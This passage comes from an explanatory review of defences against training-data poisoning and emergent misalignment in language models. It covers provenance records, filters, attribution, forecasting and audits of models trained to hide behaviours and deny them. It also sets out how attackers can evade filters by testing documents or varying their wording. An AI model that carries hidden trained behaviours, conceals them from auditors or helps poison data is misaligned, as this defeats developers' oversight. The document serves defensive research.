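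Part of the benefit may not depend on the instruction's meaning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that a model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed text in the training prompts, and then behave differently when that text is missing. Wanted behaviour can also disappear when the text is missing. Varying the wording of the instruction reduced this problem. This effect probably doesn't explain the original control experiment, because the users there gave many different reasons in different words.

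Other work has found narrower limits to inoculation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves the instruction off some clean examples, which preserves more of the wanted behaviour, but anyone can still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' false claims. The task required the models to give the correct answer as well as withhold agreement, and inoculation rarely taught them to give the correct answer.

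### How much misalignment there is

The 20% figure for GPT-4o does not carry over to other models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They scored each change as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The second model may have changed so little because LoRA, the training method, left much of it untouched. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that misalignment generally increased with size among versions of GPT-4o.

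After training on insecure code, the eight open models gave essentially no misaligned answers, on average, to the eight questions most studies use, but their average score for discrimination rose by 0.18. An auditor who used only those questions would have missed the increase.

Researchers also disagree about how to count misaligned answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the training data was malicious.

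Hao and Andrews fine-tuned a small model on ordinary datasets and read the answers that the usual LLM judge had marked as misaligned. Some had drifted into fiction after training on stories, or gave poor advice because the model lacked knowledge. Telling the judge to exclude such answers lowered the misalignment rates. Betley replied that reporting 15% instead of 5% matters less for establishing whether the effect exists, but that the distinction is crucial for comparing models.

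Differences in the training answers can also mislead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice, and the model seemed to recover after 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the answers. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick recovery with about 120 examples of secure code. That result may deserve the same check.

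These objections make any single percentage hard to trust, but they matter less for the comparison between the two datasets of insecure code. The two datasets contain the same answers, so answer length can't explain the difference, and an overly strict judge should raise both rates. However, the prompts differ in more than the stated reason, because one set asks for insecure code and the other doesn't. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of openly asking for insecure code from the effect of giving a good excuse for it.

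### A reason is part of the data

Reviewers must treat a reason inside the examples as part of the data, because removing it could make the dataset more harmful. If the requests and reasons were removed from the prompts in Betley and colleagues' control dataset, its examples would be much like the ones that caused emergent misalignment. A script that drops system prompts or shortens users' messages could accidentally remove them, so reviewers need to inspect the version that the developer will train on.

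Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a dataset's source, but an explanation that appears in every prompt may be one of those features. Moving the explanation to the dataset card would keep reviewers informed but would not protect the model.

A good reason doesn't prove that the data is safe, either. It may reassure reviewers, as descriptions sometimes did in the code review experiments, and it may also make the trained model look normal under ordinary questions. So when auditors copy features of a suspect dataset into their test questions, they should include any reasons stated in its prompts.

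## Checks that do not rely on the stated purpose

A supplier's explanation can mislead reviewers whether it appears on the dataset card or inside the examples. Hiding it removes that influence but doesn't provide other evidence about whether the data is poisoned. Reviewers can look for that evidence in where the data came from, patterns across its examples, the changes it would make to a model, and the behaviour of a model trained on it.

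### Where the data came from

A provenance record can show who wrote the examples and who has edited them since, which nobody can establish by reading them. Official bodies have begun to publish advice on this. In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST released Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce them. In May the US National Security Agency (NSA) released guidance on the data itself, *AI Data Security* (2025). It prepared the guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The main recommendations include tracking provenance, using trusted infrastructure and checking digital signatures on new versions of the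 data, as CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) reports.

To sign a dataset, the supplier computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Comparing fingerprints would catch the switched images that Carlini and colleagues warned about, but not poison that was already there when the supplier signed, as SolarWinds' customers discovered. A signature identifies whoever vouched for the data, but that person may be dishonest or mistaken, or someone may have stolen their key.

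Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of each web page, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every later change to the data. With such a log, a developer could repeat the processing on the original files and check that the result matches. This would reveal tampering between the original files and the finished dataset, much as rebuilding Orion from its source code might have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. This check works best for steps that always give the same result, such as removing duplicates, and less well for rewriting by a language model, which may produce different text each time.

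A provenance record is only as reliable as whoever kept it. The supplier of the brevity dataset could have misreported the instructions given to the model that wrote the answers, and nobody could have disproved the record by reading the file. Provenance gives independent evidence only about steps that the developer can repeat or that someone other than the supplier observed. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into how outside suppliers could prove their data is intact.

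Banerjee and Aarne suggest that companies use storage that nobody can overwrite and require more than one person to approve each change. An attacker with a single stolen account could then do much less. They want similar protection for the filters, because an insider could replace a good filter with a worse one. Developers can test for this by planting known bad examples, called canaries, and confirming that the filter still catches them. Canaries also give a rough detection rate, but only for the kind of poison they contain. All these controls slow people down, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this discourages companies from adopting them.

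A developer can also check whether the finished model has been swapped by comparing the hash of the model in use with the hash of the approved version. This does not work during training, because the parameters change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Storing every intermediate version would leave a full history, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to need an impractical amount of space.

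### What the examples contain

Suppose a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks a million examples, 250 of them poisoned. It flags about 238 of the poisoned examples and misses about 12. It also flags about 10,000 good examples, so only one flag in 43 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged example would need about 170 hours, and would still have to recognise the poison.

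Deleting everything the filter flagged would remove only 1% of the dataset, but counting the flags would not show whether an attack took place. If the filter's false-alarm rate were really 1.02%, it would flag about as many examples in a clean dataset as in the poisoned one.

Adding a second check with the same two rates gives the developer a choice:

| What the developer deletes | Poisoned examples left | Good examples lost |
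|---|---|---|
| Everything the first check flags | About 12 | About 10,000 |
| Only what both checks flag | About 24 | About 100 |
| Everything that either check flags | About 1 | About 19,900 |

These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two checks that both look for odd wording tend to miss the same well-written poison, so the second usually adds little. Draganov and colleagues' word filter and LLM judge both missed nearly all of the poisoned brevity examples, so running both would hardly have helped.

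A check on the whole dataset can use evidence that no single example contains. Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard, their filter for pictures paired with text, around repetition that an attacker cannot easily give up. A small set of poisoned examples has to push the model repeatedly towards the same behaviour, which may leave recurring phrases or unusual groupings. The attacker can make each example look normal, but removing the shared pattern should weaken the attack.

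To test this idea, the researchers made weaker and stronger versions of five attacks while keeping the share of poisoned examples the same. Scoring how well each picture matched its text caught at most 13% of the poison at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A measure that compares the examples nearest to a picture with those nearest to its text caught 90% in one attack and 75% in another, and counting repeated phrases caught all of it in a third. The poison was easier to detect in stronger attacks, although in one attack the best single measure still caught only 28%.

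An attacker who knows about the filter can sometimes hide the pattern and still keep some of the effect. In one attack, varying the wording reduced TraceGuard's detection rate to about 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from under 2% to 16%. TraceGuard takes fairly little compute because it does not require training the protected model. Li and colleagues tested it only on pictures with text, so its performance on ordinary chatbot data is unknown.

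### What the data would teach

Another kind of check estimates how an example would change a model, even if the example looks harmless. Data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and many of them use gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training would adjust the model's parameters to make that example's answer more likely. Two examples on unrelated subjects can push the parameters in similar directions.

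Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for training examples that push a model the same way as unsafe answers do. In simplified form, their score for an example *z* is

score(*z*) = average of *g*(*z*) · *g*(*u*) over a set of unsafe answers *u*,

where *g* is a compressed gradient and the dot product is large when two gradients point the same way. Computing gradients for every layer of a model is slow, so they used only the last four blocks of layers. They could then process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

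They first tried the method on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and matching secure code, with 6,000 examples of each. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models had already trained on the insecure code, and the unsafe answers were their own. A reviewer screening data before training would have neither the trained model nor its unsafe answers, so these results do not show how well the method would work as an early warning.

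The researchers' second test was closer to real screening. They took Tulu 3, a published fine-tuning collection, and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers in a separate dataset. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. Removing examples chosen by an LLM judge helped less. The examples removed by the gradient method included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems, and plain coding tasks, which few readers would think dangerous.

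This is good evidence that gradients can identify harmful influence that a judge overlooks, but it meant discarding nearly 188,000 examples. Nobody had planted poison in the collection, so the experiment gives no detection rate for an attack.

Attribution can also make mistakes that an LLM judge would avoid. In *DATE-LM* (2025), attribution methods found unsafe examples about as well as specialised LLM classifiers until the researchers added data meant to make models safer. The attribution methods then flagged much of this data as unsafe, while the classifiers were largely unaffected. A developer who deleted everything that attribution flagged could remove the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

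Persona vectors offer a faster estimate. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, in research with Anthropic. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. To score a training example, the reviewer compares its answer with the one the model would have given anyway:

score = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)].

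Here *v* is the persona vector, *x* the prompt, *y* the answer in the dataset, *y*′ the model's own answer, and *a* the internal activity each answer produces. A high score means training on the dataset's answer would probably move the model towards the trait. A quicker version leaves out the model's own answer.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared both versions with slower gradient methods. They used four datasets in which half the examples contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. Persona vectors did well when the flaw resembled the vector's trait, as misaligned opinions resemble malice. On mathematical mistakes, the quicker version sometimes failed to identify any of the harmful examples. Gradient methods were more reliable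 there, and the best results came from combining a persona vector with gradients.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the quicker version, 142 seconds with the fuller one and nearly 20 minutes with the gradient methods. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days. Reddy and colleagues' shortcuts suggest that gradient methods can be much faster, though the two teams used different equipment and models.

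Someone must choose which trait to look for, and the poison may not involve that trait. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested monitors that used a single trait, a persona vector for evil, to detect emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. Two versions both had a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, and they missed 14.7% and 16.6% of cases. A monitor that tracked seven dimensions had a better balance of misses and false alarms.

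### Forecasting from a whole dataset

The brevity dataset is a harder test because its examples seem harmless even to a judge that has been told about the bias. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied similar datasets with hidden preferences for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They averaged the internal activity that the examples produced in a copy of the model that had not been trained on them, added that average to the model's activity while it answered questions, and recorded its preferences. Averaging should make a weak signal easier to detect if most examples share it.

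A keyword check and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, detected no risk in any of the four datasets. The forecasts for the model Qwen3-14B were more informative:

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

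Three of the four forecasts had the right direction, and two were close. The method greatly underestimated the effect of the Reagan dataset and predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, when it almost disappeared. Training on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York City, so this drop may have little to do with the hidden signal.

Wang, Xu and colleagues added the average at several strengths and reported the best result for each dataset. A reviewer who did not already know the outcome could not choose the strength this way. Their datasets also contained only biased examples, and they expect mixtures to be harder. The method is still useful for deciding which behaviours to test after training. For example, a developer who saw the forecast for Reagan would know to ask the trained model about politicians.

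Language models can also read the data and forecast the effect of training on it, but simply asking them for a prediction does not work well. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked models whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. In a test with equal numbers of each outcome, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time, about the same as chance.

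The researchers did better by dividing the task. One model searched the dataset for harmful patterns and wrote a report, without being told which misbehaviour to look for. Another used the report to rate how strongly the data encouraged each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined each rating with how often that misbehaviour had appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model was to it before training. This system was right 69.7% of the time on datasets and models that were not used to fit the formula.

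Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose examples to delete. In a labelled mixture of good and bad data, an LLM classifier made better choices when it could see the forecast. The researchers also used the forecasts to filter 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Training on the remaining conversations caused the least misalignment, or tied for the least, in all four models on multiple-choice questions. In longer simulated conversations, the advantage was too small to be sure of.

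Deleting a random half of the conversations gave the worst result of any method in three of the four models, so training on less of a suspect dataset is not a dependable precaution. The forecasting model read only 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples in each dataset. That is enough to detect a common pattern, but if 250 examples in a million were poisoned, a sample of that size would usually contain none of them.

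### What remains in the trained model

Fine-tuning can leave traces that an auditor can find without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning. They gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. They then looked for words that matched this difference, and added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity to see what it would write about. A model trained on false facts about baking produced cooking terms and recipes.

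An AI agent that had these clues and could ask five questions identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent could also recognise a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. It had no access to the training data or its description in any of these tests.

The traces were strong partly because all the training examples had something in common. When Minder and colleagues added one piece of unrelated text for every ten training examples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training examples, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the general topic. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data could strengthen a backdoor, so a mixed dataset might produce a stronger backdoor with fainter traces. Neither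 team tested for both effects together.

Comparing a model before and after training shows all the changes the data caused, including those the developer wanted. For the brevity dataset, the most obvious change would probably be shorter answers. A more informative check would be to train a second model on trusted data that teaches the same skill and compare the two. Both should give short answers, but only the model trained on the poisoned data should have become more favorable toward the United Kingdom.

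The trusted data is hard to get. Draganov and colleagues had a clean version of their dataset because they had made the poisoned one themselves. A developer would have to commission or generate an equivalent, based on its own needs rather than the supplier's description. It would also need to train several models on each dataset, because models trained on identical data can behave slightly differently. The cost would be reasonable for a small fine-tuning set but too high for most pretraining data.

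An auditor without a trusted model has to search for an unknown behaviour. To test how well such searches work, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version and submitted ten guesses. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

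The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text. A similar tool, which had the suspect model write the user's next message after many varied prompts, reached 53.2%. Marks and colleagues introduced the basic technique in their 2025 auditing research. Without another model to vary the prompts, neither technique did better than chatting alone. Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than both overall, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

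This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' results, but the two teams gave their agents different information. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could not compare a model with its earlier version. They had also trained half of their models on an equal mix of hidden-behaviour examples and ordinary conversations, which weakens the traces.

The best tool's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. It succeeded more than 80% of the time when the models had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when they had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after the more effective kind of training against confession. Fine-tuning sets for chatbots consist mostly of example conversations, so a dataset reviewer should expect such a tool to be less useful.

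These success rates may also be too optimistic for a real audit. Every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent knew this, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for clean models. A stronger agent might do better. Banerjee and Aarne also expect access to training data to help auditors, and this agent had none.

### How much to rely on filters

Banerjee and Aarne argue that even a very accurate filter would let through enough poison to compromise a large model. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and an attack that needs 250 documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker can supply 1,000 times as much, and those 250,000 documents would still make up only 0.00029% of the training data.

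The same calculation can support a more favourable view of filters. If an attack needs *k* poisoned examples to survive and the filter's detection rate is *d*, the attacker must supply about

*k* / (1 − *d*)

examples. For *k* = 250, this is 5,000 at a detection rate of 95% and 250,000 at 99.9%. A quarter of a million documents may be a tiny share of the web, but they are much harder to write and place than 250, and give a dataset-level check far more to find.

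Both views depend on the filter catching each poisoned document with the same probability. An attacker who can test documents against the filter will submit only those that pass, and may need no more than 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the details of filters secret. The formula also explains why Draganov and colleagues consider filters insufficient. Their best-informed judge caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned brevity examples, so an attacker would need to supply only about 6% more.

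Filters are well worth running because they take few resources and make the simpler attacks harder, but passing them is a weak reason to trust a dataset. They become more useful when a developer combines them with checks that fail for different reasons.

Knowing where data came from can help because it lets a developer limit how much any one supplier contributes. Suppose a developer accepts at most 1,000 examples from each supplier and uses a filter that catches 95% of the poison. An attacker who needs 250 surviving examples would have to control five suppliers. The limit helps only if new identities are hard to create, and the attacker behind the XZ backdoor apparently had several.

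Auditors of the trained model can also use the results of data checks. They can use forecasts to choose which behaviours to ask about, and test phrases that recur unusually often as possible triggers. The audit can also reveal problems that the data checks missed, as direct questions did with the bias towards Reagan. Another LLM judge reading the same examples would probably have achieved less.

A developer who has used all these checks may still have a poisoned model. Limiting what the model can do on its own and monitoring it in use, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, can reduce the damage from a hidden behaviour even if nobody has found the poison.

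The evidence for combining checks is mostly indirect, because researchers usually test checks one at a time. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which security companies try to poison a copy of a developer's training system. The attackers would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages in later rounds. Developers could then see which combination of checks first stops an attack, and how much the attackers had to know to get past those checks.
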